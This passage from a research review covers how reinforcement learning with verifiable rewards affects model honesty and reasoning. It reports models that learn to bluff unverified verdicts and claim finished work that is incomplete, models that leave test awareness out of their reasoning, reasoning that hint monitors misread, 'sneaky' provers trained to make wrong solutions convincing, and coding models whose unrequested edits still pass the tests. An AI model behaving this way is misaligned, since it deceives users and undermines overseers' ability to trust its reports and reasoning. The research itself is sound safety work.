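$$\kappa = \frac{c}{b}\cdot\frac{W_o}{W_t}\cdot s$$

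- Adding up $h_i(1-h_i)$ for all buggy programs gives $W_t$, and doing the same for all correct programs gives $W_o$.
- $\tilde p$ is the success rate of counterexamples, with each buggy program weighted by $h_i(1-h_i)$.
- $s$ is the average dot product between a buggy and a correct program, divided by the average between two buggy programs.
- $c$ is how much more the right verdict earns than the wrong one on correct programs. In code review it equals $b$.

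For the Qwen coding model, $s$ was 0.89 and $W_o/W_t$ was 1.04 before training, so $\kappa$ was about 0.92. In terms of the ordinary success rate, $pr/b$ would have to exceed about 2.1 for honesty to rise from the first step. With $b = 1$, $r$ would have to exceed about 2.9, compared with 1.36 under the simple threshold.

The extra requirement is temporary. Once the model almost always recognises correct programs, $W_o$ and $\kappa$ are both close to zero. In a run with a ratio between 1 and $1+\kappa$, the model should therefore bluff more at first and recover later, as long as it still makes some attempts. With $pr/b = 1.25$, the share of buggy programs that the Qwen model caught fell from 66% to 0%, then rose to 39% by step 100. Phi's share fell from 65% to 7%, then rose to 49% by step 200. In the two-level logic puzzles, the drop was much smaller, from 99% to between 84% and 94% at the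 lowest ratios above 1.

The formula predicts the direction of a step better than the timing of the recovery. In five logic runs, $1+\kappa$ fell to $\tilde p r/b$ between steps 11 and 18, but honesty kept falling until steps 29 to 34. Much of the delay comes from the optimiser's momentum, which carries earlier updates forward. Even with momentum included, the formula predicts the turning point 4 to 8 steps too early.

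Bottman and Oblomkov also trained the Qwen model on buggy programs alone, which sets $\kappa$ to zero. After 10 steps it caught 92% of buggy programs, compared with 26% when the training data included correct ones. But by step 30 it was also calling every correct program buggy. This was a single run, but both changes match the theory.

### A race between bluffing and improvement

The success rate also changes during training, because the verifier rewards only attempts that work. Suppose that $b$ is 1, $r$ is 1.23 and the model's attempts succeed 77% of the time. An attempt then earns about 0.95 on average, which is less than $b$, so bluffs become more common. But if the success rate reaches 86% before attempts die out, an attempt earns about 1.06 and honesty can recover. Bottman and Oblomkov call this competition a race.

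To test whether improvement explains the recoveries, they ran a control in which honest verdicts earned $r$ at random, with probability equal to the starting model's $p$. The expected payment was the same at the start, but better attempts earned no more than bad ones. The table shows the share of honest verdicts at the end of training on the logic puzzles:

| Proofs | $pr/b$ | Verified payment | Random payment |
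|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level | 0.80 | 0% in all three runs | 0% |
| Two-level | 0.93 | 76% and 35% | 0% |
| Two-level | 0.95 | 68% to 85% in four runs | 0% to 1% in four runs |
| Three-level | 0.92 | 20% to 47% in three runs | At most 0.2% in three runs |

In the runs with the verified reward set at 0.95, the success rate rose from 77% to between 86% and 87%. Late in training, attempts were valid 12 percentage points more often than the starting model's. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute about 11 of those points to better attempts and one to the model choosing easier puzzles, which can also raise the success rate.

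Bottman and Oblomkov also simulated the race, using constants fitted to runs at other ratios. For the two-level puzzles with verified rewards, the simulation gave no chance of survival at 0.80, and none of the three actual runs survived. At 0.93 it gave a chance of 15% to 59%, and one of two runs survived. At 0.95 it gave near certainty, and all four survived. For the three-level puzzles at 0.92, they recorded a predicted chance of 4% to 13% per run before the runs had finished, and none of the three survived. The simulation predicted the path less accurately, since the actual dips at 0.95 were deeper and longer than the simulated ones.

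### Paying too much for bug reports

The simple threshold suggests that a higher $r$ can only help. But rewarding the verdict "buggy" on buggy programs also makes the model more likely to give it on correct ones. The net push towards "buggy" on correct programs is proportional to

$$s'\,W_t\,(\tilde p\,r - b) - W_o\,c$$

where $s'$ measures how strongly updates on buggy programs carry over to correct ones. If this is positive, the model starts calling correct programs buggy. For both code models, measurements before training put this ceiling at a $pr/b$ of about 2.15 to 2.2, just above the point where honesty rises from the first step. Almost no ratio avoids both the early dip and the false alarms.

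The table shows results at the end of training, which lasted 200 steps for Phi at 1.25 and 100 steps for all other runs. The last column is the simple average of the two shares before it.

| Model | $pr/b$ | Buggy programs judged buggy | Correct programs judged correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before training | 66% | 80% | 73% |
| | 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| | 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 68% |
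| | 2 | 74% | 79% | 76.5% |
| | 3 | 93% | 45% | 69% |
| Phi | Before training | 65% | 74% | 69.5% |
| | 0.95 | 3% | 100% | 51.5% |
| | 1.25 | 49% | 94% | 71.5% |
| | 1.6 | 58% | 86% | 72% |
| | 2 | 66% | 78% | 72% |
| | 3 | 87% | 52% | 69.5% |

Both models caught the most bugs at a ratio of 3. But at that ratio, about half of their verdicts on correct programs were false alarms, and the average was lower than at a ratio of 2. For each model, every row after the first is a single run, so small differences between averages mean little.

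The extreme case would be to give no reward for unproved claims. This works on the logic puzzles, where either verdict can come with a proof, and models trained this way stayed between 90% and 99.5% honest. In code review, a verdict of "correct" comes without a proof, so it would never be rewarded, and a model could gain reward only by calling programs buggy.

### Paying generously, then cutting

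A lower ratio $r/b$ should be enough once a model has improved its attempts and can identify the items on which the unchecked verdict is true. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore propose starting with a ratio safely above the threshold and lowering it once the model's current success rate, multiplied by the new ratio, exceeds 1.

The two-level logic model was trained for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, which was then cut to 0.95, still calculated with the original $p$. By then the success rate had risen to about 87%, so the effective ratio was 1.06. Honesty stayed between 89% and 99% over the next 100 steps. In models trained at 0.95 from the start, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% before recovering.

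The benefit was larger for the three-level puzzles. For these puzzles, the first phase rewarded only verified answers and raised the success rate from 66% to 77%. Bottman and Oblomkov then set $r/b$ to 1.39, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.92 for the original model and 1.07 for the improved one. Three runs from the improved model ended between 78% and 82% honest, compared with 20% to 47% for three runs from the original. The better runs all started from the same improved model, so they don't show how reliably the first phase works.

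The rule for when to cut may be too cautious. In one two-level run, the generous phase used random rewards and left the success rate at 76%, so the effective ratio after the cut was only 0.93. The model's honesty fell to 29% once verified rewards began but ended at 83%.

### What a collapsed model still represents

In ten models that had collapsed to always answering "derivable", internal activity still differed between derivable and underivable puzzles. Bottman and Oblomkov measured this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They fitted the probe to the two-level logic model before reinforcement learning and applied it unchanged to the collapsed models. Given one puzzle of each kind, it scored the derivable one higher 92% to 99% of the time.

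The scores of underivable puzzles had nevertheless shifted. With its original cutoff, the probe classified between 55% and 98% of them as derivable, in line with the models' answers. The information was still present after the collapse, which supports describing the behaviour as bluffing, but the probe does not show that the model uses this information when choosing an answer. A monitor using the original cutoff would also have missed most of the bluffs.

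### Reports on finished work

Test-based rewards also usually leave a coding model's closing summary unchecked. Responses that pass probably end with a claim of success more often than responses that fail, so under the covariance rule, training should make such claims more frequent overall. The model could then claim success even when its work is incomplete. Bottman and Oblomkov's threshold would apply more directly if a judge also rewarded claims of completion without checking them.

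AI companies measure this kind of honesty in finished models and publish some results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task. But it was more likely than recent models to follow instructions to assert something it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low. Anthropic's July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

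In one test of an earlier group of models, the model summarises a coding session in which tests fail and features are missing. According to an analysis of the Claude Fable 5 system card by Digital Applied (2026), the summaries were dishonest 4.6% of the time for Fable 5, 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic also describes Opus 4.8 as much less likely than any previous model to leave flawed code unreported.

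These comparisons do not isolate the effect of RLVR either, because each finished model went through several training stages. The fall from 65.2% to about 4% could come from changes to RLVR, separate training for honesty, or other differences between the models.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs of test awareness influencing the model's choices in 43% of its automated behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The audits cover many kinds of behaviour, and Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse. If it makes models more honest, tests of their summaries will understate how often they mislead users.

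## Whether reasoning stays readable

A model's reasoning is often the only record of how it reached an answer. RLVR rewards the answer, so the reasoning can change during training in any way that keeps the answers right. Three of its properties matter to a reader, and each needs its own test:

| Property | Question | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | Can a reader follow the text? | A judge model rates it, or people check solutions against the clock |
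| Sufficiency | Does the text lead a reader to the answer? | A second model answers from the reasoning alone, or from part of it |
| Causal importance | Did the model's answer depend on the text? | Researchers cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake, and see whether the answer changes |

Suppose a model is asked how many of the first 100 positive integers are divisible by 3, 4 and 5. The answer is 1, because such a number must be a multiple of 60. If the model writes only that it will check each condition carefully, the text is legible but not sufficient. If it gives the argument about 60 in a mixture of English and Chinese, the text is sufficient, but many people can't follow it. If it gives the argument in clear English but would have answered 1 anyway, the text is legible and sufficient but has no causal importance.

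### Mixed languages

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese is the best-known loss of legibility under RLVR. For its successor DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}$$

In a comparison, consistency fell over time in training without this reward and held steady with it. The reward slightly lowered coding performance, but DeepSeek accepted this because people find the result more readable.

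Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, trace the mixing to RLVR. They gave models the MATH500 problems in Chinese and counted the responses that switched language at least once. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had not gone through RLVR, switched in 8.8% of responses, while QwQ-32B-Preview, a related model that had, switched in 77.4%. In the DeepSeek family, DeepSeek-V3 switched in 8.4% and DeepSeek-R1 in 27.1%. With English problems, each of these models switched in at most 0.6% of responses.

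One result contradicts DeepSeek's account. DeepSeek-R1-Zero switched language in only 10.9% of responses, less often than DeepSeek-R1, although only DeepSeek-R1 was trained with the consistency reward. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because their sampling method always picks the most likely next token. They also examined checkpoints from a single training run, which is better evidence than comparing released models. Language mixing increased during training, and mixed-language responses were correct more often than single-language responses to the same problem, so training that rewards correct answers would favour mixing.

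To test whether mixing languages helps, Li and colleagues blocked QwQ-32B-Preview from producing English words when the problem was in Chinese. Accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points, but the same restriction raised accuracy on fill-in-the-blank problems from China's college entrance exam. Mixing therefore helps sometimes, although the model doesn't always switch languages at the right time. Blocking words after training may also exaggerate the benefit of mixing, because it forces the model to reason in a way it wasn't trained to. When DeepSeek discouraged mixing during training, performance fell only slightly.

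The benefit of switching languages may come more from using a language the model handles well than from the switching. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) restricted models to particular scripts on logic puzzles. On Hindi puzzles, restricting the model to Latin script raised accuracy by 44% to 115% relative to unrestricted reasoning. Reasoning in the puzzle's own script gave the lowest accuracy for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, so speakers of these languages may be unable to read the most accurate reasoning. Allowing both Latin and Chinese script worked no better than allowing only one.

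### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure causal importance by cutting the reasoning short. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives its final answer after only the first $k$ of the $T$ tokens in its reasoning. The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is

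$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two yes-or-no distributions with these probabilities. It is 0 when they are equal and, with logarithms to base 2, at most 1.

If the model would give its answer with probability 0.9 at every point in the reasoning, its CIR is 0. If the probability is 0.1 during the first half and 0.9 during the second half, CIR is about 0.27. But if the probability rises after the first tenth, CIR is only about 0.05, although the answer depended on the text just as much. A low score can therefore also mean that the model reached its answer early and kept writing.

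The second measure is the sufficiency of reasoning (SR). Yu and colleagues delete the final answer from the reasoning and have GPT-4o mini work out the answer twice, once with the original question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. Reasoning can pass this test without containing every step, but it may fail if it refers to "the given matrix" without copying it out, even though a user who has the question could follow it.

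Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle. CIR fell on 19 of them, and SR fell on 17. On 18 of the 40, CIR ended below 0.1. On geometry problems, the model learned to write out concrete calculations, and both CIR and SR rose. On puzzles about rotating and cropping a matrix, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

This is probably because the model didn't need to reason in writing on many of these puzzles. Yu and colleagues trained another copy to answer immediately. On puzzles where both measures had ended below 0.15, this copy was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than the one trained to reason. On the other puzzles, the reasoning model was 18 points more accurate. When the reasoning doesn't affect the answer, the reward does nothing to keep it informative. CIR and SR rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

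The quality of the reasoning before training also matters. Puzzles with a higher SR at the start tended to have a higher SR at the end, with a rank correlation of 0.62. Yu and colleagues therefore took eight kinds of puzzle on which both measures had ended near zero, and first trained the model on explanations written by o3-mini, without the final answers. RLVR followed as before:

| Number of explanations | CIR after RLVR | SR after RLVR |
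|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | About 0.4 | About 0.65 |
| 512 | About 0.4 | About 0.75 |

Accuracy reached about 30% without explanations and roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. Adding SR or CIR to the reward also worked without any explanations from another model. Rewarding one measure generally improved the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise its SR just by repeating the question, so Yu and colleagues also used a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question from the reasoning. Scores on this version also rose.

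### Finding the steps that mattered

Even when an answer depends on the reasoning as a whole, a reader may not be able to tell which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measure each step's effect by having the model continue 50 times from every point in its reasoning. They call a step consequential if it changes the probability of the original final answer by more than 0.1.

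In one response to a geometry problem, the model wrote twice that it might have made a mistake. The first time, it suggested checking the problem's setup, which changed nothing. The second time, it checked the coordinates of a point and found a sign error, and the probability of its final answer rose from about 52% to 94%. The two steps look almost equally important in the written reasoning.

When Qwen3-1.7B answered mathematics problems with its extended reasoning mode off, only about 2% of steps were consequential, and even fewer were with the mode on. Du and colleagues trained language models to find these steps from the text. In responses that ended in a wrong answer, 55% to 60% of the top-ranked steps were consequential, close to the best possible score given the measurement noise. In correct responses, only 8% to 16% were. These percentages cover the 0.5% of steps that each model ranked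 highest, on problems similar to its training problems.

Even a logically necessary step leaves the probability unchanged if the model would write an equivalent step every time it continued from the same point. A model may therefore still need the 98% of its reasoning that isn't consequential in this sense. But the 2% figure means that someone reading a clear solution can easily misjudge where the model was in danger of going wrong.

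### Legibility after training on correctness

In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a judge model, GPT-OSS 20B, to score how easy the text is to follow, which Yu and colleagues' measures don't test. They trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO on 1,250 reasoning questions, rewarding only correct answers, and tested it on four other benchmarks. Its average legibility score was 2.1 points lower after this training than before. The score fell on all four benchmarks, though the drop is small and comes from a single judge.

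Their alternative, Reasoning Execution by Multiple Listeners (REMUL), rewards reasoning that other models can continue. It cuts the reasoning off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines and gives each part to three models, the listeners, which finish the reasoning and answer. The reward is the number of these nine answers that match the original model's answer, whether or not that answer is right. A separate stage then trains the model on correct final answers without training on the reasoning text. The table gives averages over the four benchmarks:

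| Training of Qwen3-14B | Accuracy | Legibility, out of 100 | Truncation score | Added-mistake score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 93.2 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Correctness only | 54.0% | 91.1 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Listener agreement only | 48.1% | 94.7 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Both rewards added together | 49.8% | 93.2 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 94.1 | 0.46 | 0.73 |

The last two columns measure how much the reasoning affects the answer. The truncation score is higher if the model needs more of its reasoning to answer correctly, and the added-mistake score is higher if errors inserted into the reasoning change the answer more often. A model that gets better at the problems may need less reasoning to answer them, which would also lower the truncation score. That can't be the whole explanation, because REMUL raised both accuracy and the truncation score.

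A model could earn the listener reward by stating its answer in the first line, since the listeners would then copy it. The higher truncation scores suggest that this didn't happen much. Using one randomly chosen listener instead of three removed the accuracy gains on the two benchmarks where Sivakumaran and colleagues tried it.

Adding the two rewards together worked poorly because the correctness reward stopped improving during training. The weights may be part of the cause, since a right answer earned 3 points while listener agreement could earn 9. Yu and colleagues did not have this problem when they added SR or CIR to the reward, but their maximum bonus for SR was no larger than the reward for a right answer.

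### Why monitorability can rise at the same time

Other experiments found that RLVR made reasoning more informative. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, study monitorability, which is how well a monitor can tell from the reasoning what influenced an answer. Most of their tests put a hint in the prompt, and a second language model reads the reasoning to judge whether the hint influenced the response. The score is

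$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{specificity}$$

A monitor that detects 70% of the influenced responses and clears 90% of the others scores 0.63, while one that flags every response scores 0.

Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on several kinds of data. Instruction-following data consists of tasks whose responses must satisfy checkable constraints. The table shows average changes in the score on science, code and some general questions:

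| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four kinds | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The first column uses the best checkpoint in each run, so random variation makes the early gains look somewhat larger than they are. The gains depended on the difficulty of the training problems. The smaller model's average score was 0.21 when it trained on mathematics problems it usually failed, compared with 0.39 for easy problems. Raising the response limit during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens also lowered the score, from 0.36 to 0.29.

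These results don't necessarily conflict with the falls in CIR, because reasoning can reveal a hint without determining the answer. Monitorability tended to be higher when the model's responses were less varied and when both its reasoning and its answer attended more to the prompt. It tended to be lower when the answer attended more to the reasoning. Xiong and colleagues warn that high scores could give a false sense of monitorability if the reasoning only justifies an answer that the model took from the prompt.

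Du and colleagues' experiments support this concern. When Qwen3-1.7B judged personal disputes, 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step. After the researchers added a cue suggesting an answer, only 15% did. Hint tests may therefore examine reasoning when it has unusually little effect on the answer.

Xiong and colleagues also tested whether changing the conclusion of a piece of reasoning changed the model's answer. Qwen3-4B checkpoints that did well on this test usually also had high monitorability, so the gains probably didn't come only from mentioning hints. The relationship was less consistent for the smaller model.

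The starting models and tasks differ too. Xiong and colleagues began with models that had already learned to write long reasoning, while Yu and colleagues began with models that hadn't, and used many puzzles that don't require it. Neither difference fully explains Sivakumaran and colleagues' results. Their Qwen3-14B could already reason at length, but when a hint changed its answer, it acknowledged the hint 65.9% of the time before training on correctness alone and 63.6% afterward. They trained it on only five kinds of reasoning question, and narrow training data also gave some of the smallest gains in monitorability. They also found acknowledgements by searching for particular words, whereas Xiong and colleagues used a monitor that read the reasoning. The narrow data and the word search could both matter, but no experiment has separated their effects.

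### Training solutions to be checkable

A direct way to keep solutions readable is to reward those that a weaker model can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) began by training a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right.

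People had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They judged solutions from the model before training reliably, but were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in training. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model often got wrong, where checking is most useful.

The remedy is a game between two language models. The prover writes solutions, and a much smaller model, which acts as the game's verifier, scores how convincing they are. Unlike an answer key, this checker doesn't have the right answer when it scores a solution. Training alternates between two phases:

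1. The checker learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover receives instructions to be either helpful or sneaky. A helpful prover earns reward for convincing correct solutions, and a sneaky prover for convincing incorrect ones.

Training on the sneaky solutions helps the checker find subtle errors, so the helpful prover can't succeed just by writing solutions that look convincing. The aim is for the checker to accept the helpful prover's correct solutions and reject any incorrect solution that a similar model could write.

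In the version that worked best, the reward depends on how far a solution's score lies above or below the average for its group:

| Solution | Checker's score minus average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Incorrect | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Correct | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Incorrect | −2 | −1 | −1 |

A correct but unconvincing solution gets a reward of −1, the same as an unconvincing wrong one. Training therefore doesn't reward the helpful prover for correct solutions that the checker can't follow, which may lower its accuracy on problems where its best method is hard to explain.

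Over several rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the original model's and more often correct. But the prover was still less accurate than the model trained only on correctness, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the prover's accuracy at about 60% and the correctness-only model's at about 80%.

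The checker's size also mattered. Training worked when the checker used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it used a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and the solutions were poor. When the checker was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict the checker's mistakes more easily.

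Kirchner and colleagues also tried giving the helpful prover the checker's score only when its solution was correct, and a fixed penalty otherwise. This reward puts correctness first, but training went less well. The sneaky prover did not consistently take longer to fool the checker in later rounds. The researchers suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions developed different styles, so the checker could tell them apart without learning to find errors.

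### A separate translator

Kim and Lee avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. A solver trains only on correctness. A translator then rewrites each solution so that a small checker can follow it, and must keep the solver's answer. In the game's sneaky role, a translator receives the right answer and tries to make a wrong one convincing.

They trained Llama-2-7B on grade-school mathematics, with a 1.5-billion-parameter checker:

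| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, similar to the 2024 method | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. The comparison with the single prover probably overstates the advantage, because Kim and Lee didn't let that prover reason before writing its solution. They observed that the translations became shorter and more structured but ran no tests with people, so it is still unknown whether people can check them more reliably.

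Another weakness of the reward is that, when the solver is wrong, the translator loses fewer points for a convincing translation than for an unconvincing one. If the checker's score is above average, the translator loses points in proportion to the score, which should discourage convincing translations of wrong answers. But if the score is below average, the translator loses a fixed 2 points. The scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each group of four, so none can be more than 1.73 above average, and the proportional loss is always smaller than 2.

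A translation also can't show how the solver reached its answer. RLVR can still make the solver's own reasoning hard to read, and the translator only has to write a good argument for the same conclusion. That argument is enough for a user who wants to check a proof, but not for someone who wants to know whether the solver relied on a hint or a shortcut.

### Reasoning that weaker models can use

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, test how useful a strong model's reasoning is to a weaker one. They give a small model the first part of a strong model's correct reasoning and let it finish the problem. Their measure, transfer utility, is the small model's average accuracy over starting points from 2% to 100% of the way through the reasoning. This mainly tests sufficiency, since the text has to supply the steps that the small model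 can't work out for itself.

The study covers 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 openly available models, on mathematics, science and law-school admission questions. More accurate models tended to have lower transfer utility, but the relationship was weak (rank correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate at 81% and ranked second to last for transfer utility. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, both 70% accurate, ranked first and third. The models differ in much more than their RLVR training, so the comparison can't show that RLVR lowers transfer utility.

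Some of the reasoning most useful to small models was long and repetitive. Gemma-3-12B averaged 686 tokens and ranked seventh for transfer utility, while OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716 and ranked second. Length alone doesn't explain the rankings, which stayed broadly similar after Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for it. The rankings also stayed similar when the small models were given only the text before the answer first appeared. But the best reasoning for a small model may be too long for a person to check in 45 seconds. Kirchner and colleagues found that training against a small checker also helped people check solutions, though on short grade-school problems.

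### Denser reasoning in a frontier model

Roytburg and colleagues left out the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because outside users see only summaries of their reasoning. A summary can be clear even when the full reasoning is hard to follow, so the public depends largely on the companies' own reports to know whether the reasoning is readable.

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon and difficult language. The card also reports that when the model is aware of a test or a grader, it doesn't always mention this in its reasoning, and clearer wording wouldn't reveal what the model leaves out.

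## Unrequested changes that pass the check

A good fix for `median` makes the function return the right values and leaves the rest of the program unchanged. Software engineers call the first requirement a postcondition and the second a frame condition. The three tests in the example check only the postcondition, so Fix C passes even though it rewrites two unrelated functions.

Postconditions are easier to test than the absence of other changes, because the task usually states them. A request to fix `median` implies what the function should return, but it doesn't list every other function, file and setting that should stay the same. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) suggests comparing the whole final state with the expected one. This is harder than checking a few requested values, because details such as timestamps vary between correct runs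 and some tasks have several correct outcomes.

### Edits under a unit-test reward

The clearest evidence of how side effects change during RLVR comes from debugging. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO on 5,274 Python programs containing single-line bugs. The reward depended only on whether the returned program passed its tests. The prompt told the model to make minimal edits and not to reformat correct lines, but the reward did not penalize it for ignoring these instructions.

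At first, the average edit size rose and fell with the pass rate. Once the pass rate began to level off, the average edit on the training set grew from 3.94 to 8.28 lines. The model also became more likely to change programs that had no bug. On a validation set of 200 correct programs, the share it returned unchanged fell from 30.8% at the start of training to 20.5% over the last three evaluations.

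The style filter can explain why the model left fewer correct programs unchanged. Every program in the training data fails its tests, so returning it unchanged never earns a reward. The model can learn to always edit, even when a program is correct, much as training on mathematics led to answering even unanswerable problems.

The growth in edit size is harder to explain. In samples from the untrained model, smaller edits were slightly more likely to pass, with an average correlation of 0.13 within each task. By the covariance rule, selection should therefore have made edits slightly smaller, at least at first. The correlation may have changed during training, or amplification or spillover between tasks may have caused the growth. Zhan and colleagues call the unit-test reward the root cause of the larger edits but don't test these possibilities separately.

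Edits also didn't grow consistently on the 1,205 held-out tasks. After unit-test training, the average edit was slightly smaller than in the untrained models at 4 and 9 billion parameters, and slightly larger at 27 billion. The growth on the training set began partway through the run, so the two comparisons have different starting points. Edit precision, the share of changed lines that the repair needed, fell at all three sizes, though by only about two points for the 9-billion-parameter model. Zhan and colleagues report variation between runs only for their own method.

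### Rewarding the lines that repair something

PreciseCoder, the method that Zhan and colleagues propose, adds a reward for precise edits. Each training program comes with a reference repair, which the method splits into one block per bug. To find out whether the model fixed a particular bug, the method takes the complete reference repair, replaces the block for that bug with the model's own edit, and runs the tests. If they pass, the model gets credit for the bug. Recall and precision are then

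$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i f_i, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_i f_i\,\min(e_i,\, d_i + \epsilon)$$

where $m$ is the number of bugs, $\ell$ is the number of lines the model changed, and $f_i$ is 1 if the model fixed bug $i$ and 0 otherwise. The number $e_i$ counts the fewest lines of the model's edit that still fix the bug, $d_i$ is the length of the reference block, and $\epsilon$ allows a few extra lines.

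The second reward is $F_1$, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Recall counts as 1 if the program passes all its tests. Suppose changing one line repairs `median`. A model that changes only that line gets a precision and an $F_1$ of 1. If it also rewrites nine other lines, the test verdict is the same, but precision falls to 0.1 and $F_1$ to about 0.18. PreciseCoder combines $F_1$ with the test verdict and gives the verdict twice the weight.

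The extra reward matters most when all attempts in a group pass, as they did in 51% of groups during one PreciseCoder run. The pass/fail verdict alone produces no update for such a group, but $F_1$ gives more precise repairs a higher reward.

The table compares PreciseCoder with training on the verdict alone and with EA-GRPO, an earlier method that penalises the number of changed lines. The last two columns come from a separate set of 1,512 correct programs.

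| Model | Training | Tasks passed | Edit precision | Lines changed | Correct programs left unchanged | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | None | 36.5% | 35.8% | 15.3 | 30.6% | 19.3% |
| | Verdict only | 55.1% | 30.0% | 13.8 | 19.3% | 17.8% |
| | EA-GRPO | 53.3% | 58.6% | 3.7 | 43.3% | 18.8% |
| | PreciseCoder | 55.3% | 64.9% | 3.0 | 48.0% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | None | 41.2% | 43.9% | 13.7 | 36.6% | 18.7% |
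| | Verdict only | 63.9% | 41.7% | 11.9 | 30.7% | 11.4% |
| | EA-GRPO | 59.3% | 67.0% | 3.5 | 47.0% | 13.5% |
| | PreciseCoder | 62.5% | 67.7% | 3.0 | 51.6% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 72.9% | 49.8% | 7.4 | 31.1% | 15.5% |
| | Verdict only | 76.3% | 43.2% | 7.9 | 26.9% | 12.6% |
| | EA-GRPO | 77.3% | 77.0% | 2.7 | 44.4% | 16.6% |
| | PreciseCoder | 79.3% | 79.2% | 2.6 | 45.8% | 11.1% |

PreciseCoder cut the average edit to about three lines. Its pass rate was close to that of verdict-only training for the two smaller models and three points higher for the largest, though the latter result comes from a single run. GPT-5.6 Sol passed more tasks (86.1%), but its edit precision was 61.5% and it changed 4.1 lines on average.

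The method also helped on larger repairs than those in its training data. On SWE-bench Verified, the 9-billion-parameter model resolved 32.7% of issues with PreciseCoder and 28.1% with verdict-only training. Its successful patches changed an average of 29% more lines than the reference patches with PreciseCoder and 58% more with verdict-only training.

The largest model is another case in which verdict-only training didn't enlarge edits. Its successful patches on this benchmark were 62% larger than the reference patches before training, 47% larger after verdict-only training and 42% larger with PreciseCoder. In another test, Zhan and colleagues applied the correct patch before the model started. The untrained model then broke 11.0% of the repositories. Verdict-only training raised this to 13.1%, and PreciseCoder lowered it to 8.9%.

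### Why a size penalty can cost passes

Compared with verdict-only training, EA-GRPO lowered the pass rate by 1.8 points for the smallest model and 4.6 points for the middle one, but raised it by one point for the largest. Zhan and colleagues attribute the losses to the weak link between edit size and correctness. A small edit can easily be wrong, so rewarding small edits does little to help the model find the right repair. $F_1$ correlates with passing at more than 0.62.

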